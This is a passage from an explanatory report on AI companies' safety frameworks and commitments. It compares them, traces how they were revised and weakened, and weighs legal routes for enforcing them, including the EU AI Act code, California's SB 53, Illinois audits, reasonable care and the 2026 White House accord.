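| Amazon | 58% | 18% |
| Meta | 48% | 21% |

The criteria were different in 2025, so that year's lower scores don't show that the companies became less careful. Meta moved ahead of Google DeepMind, partly because Meta's framework describes in detail how a model might lead to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's contains more phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

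SaferAI's researchers checked whether a framework described a process but didn't judge the quality of that process. A company could earn a high mark for a clear threshold that was too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also earn marks for promises it didn't keep. xAI, for instance, committed to share its evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a *model card*, a document that reports a model's abilities and test results. SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

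#### Newer evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so its specific findings, such as the one on pause commitments, deserve more weight than its grades.

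*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

This figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. Including them, weakenings make up just under half of all changes. But a new promise to publish a report doesn't necessarily make up for a lost promise to pause, so a count can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall.

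Zhu also checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn about each change. On a strict reading, the accounts did not identify 64% of the changes. If a general mention of the type of commitment counts, the figure falls to 30%. On the strict reading, the accounts missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and its announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

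Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and AI models did the first pass and the reliability checks. Two other models classified a sample, and their totals were within a few percentage points on silence and up to eight points lower on weakening. A second human reader would better test whether the categories make sense.

All these studies rely on what companies publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

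### Legal routes from practice to duty

Legislators can turn a practice into a duty in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides whether a developer has done enough:

| Route | What the developer must do | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Manage severe risks, by following the code or in another adequate way | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The state, using the developer's own promises |
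| Illinois's SB 315 | Have independent audits from 2028 | An auditor |
| Reasonable care | Be as careful as a reasonable company would be | A court, usually after someone has suffered harm |

#### A code that helps show compliance

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have the same duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. One that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

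Signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. They also have to review it at least once a year, send the office any update within five business days, and explain how and why they changed it. For breaches of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### A duty to keep one's own promises

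California's law relies more on what the developer chooses to write. A large developer must publish a framework that also covers models it uses only internally. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. The law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for a company with $10 billion in revenue it is 0.01%, though fines for several violations could add up to more. The EU's maximum for the larger company would be $300 million.

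SaferAI's researchers note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A framework might say that the company "will delay release" if a model fails a test, or that it "may consider delaying release". If the company released the model anyway, it would clearly be in violation only under the first wording.

#### Required audits

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, which researchers who read only public documents can't do.

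But an audit's rigor depends on what the auditor has to check. Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for outside reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, an auditor could confirm that a company had held every required meeting without checking whether its safeguards worked. Illinois has required audits before auditors have a common standard, although the 2028 date leaves some time to write one.

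#### Tests that change with practice

A legislature can also use a general legal test whose meaning changes as methods improve. The AI Act, for example, requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art". The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at a given time, and state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

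Under the code's definition, a method can count as best practice solely because developers accept it. The higher standard, "state of the art", partly guards against this, since developers can't meet it just by copying one another.

*Reasonable care* is the usual test for negligence in American law. A company must be as careful as a reasonable company would be in the same situation. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied this duty to catastrophic harm from AI.

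Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

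The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the test as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution and

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an extra safety test costs a developer $2 million and would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so the developer should run the test even if none of its rivals do.

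This makes reasonable care a useful check on an industry whose members copy each other's weak practices. However, lawyers would argue about every number in the formula, and a court usually applies it only after the harm has happened. A developer that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for the damage.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

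- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method.

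Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standards for the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says this kind of deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of the work, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

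The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. An experienced auditor could help a company write better standards, but would later have to judge what it had helped write.

These dates improve on the 2023 White House commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticised for lacking a monitoring system. But the milestones that CNA lists don't include publishing the auditors' findings. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House also declined to publish a model evaluation framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. If the audits also stay private, outsiders won't know whether the companies have kept their promises.

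A federal task force on AI may propose the next step. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report would therefore be due around 1 February, a day after the companies' last deadline, which is too soon for the task force to learn much from the audits.

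### Whether to make practices law early

Supporters of early laws want to bring the least careful developers up to a minimum standard and make promises enforceable. Critics worry that early laws will entrench weak practices, favour large companies and lead developers to promise less. Experience with safety frameworks supports some of these claims better than others.

#### A minimum for the least careful

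At least six companies signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework, apparently without any penalty. A law can require companies like these to produce one. Mistral, one of them, signed the EU code in 2025, so it will have to give the AI Office a framework for any model capable enough to fall under the code's safety rules.

However, the minimum has gaps. A small company with a dangerous model could fall below California's revenue threshold. Requiring every developer to have a framework also doesn't ensure that the frameworks are good, as the median score of 18% suggests. The argument for early laws is therefore strong if the goal is to get companies to publish something, but weaker if the goal is to improve what they publish.

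#### Enforceable promises

A company that misses a deadline under the White House accord risks only embarrassment, while one that breaks a firm promise in its SB 53 framework risks a fine. This is an advantage of legislation, but California has to discover the broken promise first, which audits like those in Illinois would make easier. The maximum fine may also be too small to change a large developer's plans.

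#### Frozen practices

There is little sign so far that the laws have stopped developers from revising their practices. Five of the revisions Zhu studied came after California's law took effect, and Anthropic issued four versions of a separate framework for legal compliance between December 2025 and July 2026. Developers can revise freely because both laws leave them a lot of choice about methods.

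The danger is greater for a law that names a particular test, since models may reach near-perfect scores on the test long before legislators amend the law. Legislators may also have made frameworks hard to replace by requiring them. If researchers found a better way to manage severe risks, developers would still have to write frameworks until the law changed.

#### An advantage for large developers

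Compliance often costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If an audit cost $2 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue, and one with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. California's revenue limit protects the smallest companies from most of this burden but also creates the gap in coverage.

Smaller developers can write good policies. SaferAI's researchers found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the best framework came from outside a group of five leading developers. G42, for example, promised annual external audits. But some companies outside that group, such as Microsoft, are very large, and companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

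The largest developers may gain more from their influence over the rules. They met separately with the chairs who wrote the EU code, and the code's definition of best practice depends on what developers accept.

#### An incentive to promise less

The most serious objection to California's approach is that it punishes a company for breaking a clear promise but not for making a vague one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it will have to break a promise to delay a release. If the fine is $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $50,000. The developer can reduce that cost to almost nothing by changing "will" to "may".

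Developers do weaken their promises, but the evidence doesn't show that the law is the reason. In Zhu's study, 78% of changed commitments became weaker in the revisions before California's law took effect, and 72% did in those after it. The difference means little because it compares only three revisions with five. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the bill, although it may have expected the law.

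Anthropic's decision to move its security audit promises from its main policy to its compliance framework is a more worrying sign. If other companies do the same, they could keep a narrow document for regulators and a more flexible one for the public, and readers would have to read both to know what a company had promised.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what every framework must contain, such as the test results that would stop a release. They can also make weakened promises easier to notice. Zhu proposes that developers list every important change to a commitment and say whether each one strengthened or weakened it. This is feasible, since Anthropic has published marked-up versions for five of the seven revisions of its main policy. But it didn't publish one for the largest revision, in which it dropped its promise to pause.
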